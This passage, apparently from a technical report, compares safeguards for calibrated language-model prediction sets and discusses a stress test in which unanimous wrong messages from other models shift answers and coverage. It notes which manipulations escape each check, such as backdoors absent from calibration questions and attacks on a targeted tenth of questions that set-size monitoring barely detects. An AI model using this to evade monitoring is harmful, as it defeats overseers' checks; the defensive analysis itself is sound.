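| Recalibration after every model change | Thresholds that no longer fit the weights | Backdoors whose cue is absent from the calibration questions | A full set of calibration runs |
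| Fixed reference questions, rerun after every change | Set sizes that move while answers stay the same | Altered live inputs and messages | Repeated runs on the reference questions |
| Stress tests before deployment | Models whose scores move under known kinds of pressure | New kinds of pressure | Extra runs under every condition |
| Monitoring of live set sizes | Broad changes in reported uncertainty | Attacks on a few questions, and changes that cancel out | Little, since it needs no labels |
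| Labelled audits of subgroups | Lost coverage in the groups chosen | Losses in groups nobody thought to check | Expert labels for live questions |

Recalibration can also hide manipulation, because it restores normal coverage even when someone has flattened the model's probabilities. A team should therefore compare set sizes on the reference questions before it accepts a new threshold. If the set sizes have changed a lot but the answers haven't, that is a reason to investigate the update, although an ordinary update could also have this effect.

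Hu and Su propose a stress test that measures how often a model changes its answer after reading unanimous wrong messages. In two sets of experiments with six models each, the rank correlation between this rate and coverage under attack was −0.89 and −0.71, so models that switched more often tended to lose more coverage. Confidence and accuracy without the messages were poor predictors of this loss. The ranking also carried over between tasks in 35 of 42 pairs, but more weakly, with a median correlation of −0.49. These figures are imprecise because each set included only six models.

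Counting changed answers cannot detect an attack that leaves the model's answers unchanged. To detect one, the test has to record how far the correct answer's score moves, including on questions where the model's answer stays the same. Score movement ranked the models less consistently, with correlations of −0.89 and −0.49, but the score determines whether the correct answer stays in the prediction set. Testing 200 questions with and without the messages would take 8,000 runs for a reasoning model that needs 20 samples per question.

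Hu and Su also advise against letting a system act alone on single-option sets when it reads messages from other models. This would stop it from acting on a wrong answer that the messages had made look certain, but someone would have to review every question the system could otherwise have handled alone.

Monitoring set sizes would easily have detected the messages when they accompanied every question, because the share of single-option sets fell from 44.6% to 9.2%, or from about 22 to 5 in every 50 questions. If the attacker had targeted a random tenth of the questions, the share would have fallen only to about 41%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take around 1,200 questions, even if the normal rate were known exactly. An attacker who targeted the tenth on which the model was least confident would be even harder to detect this way, because those questions tend to have large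 sets already.
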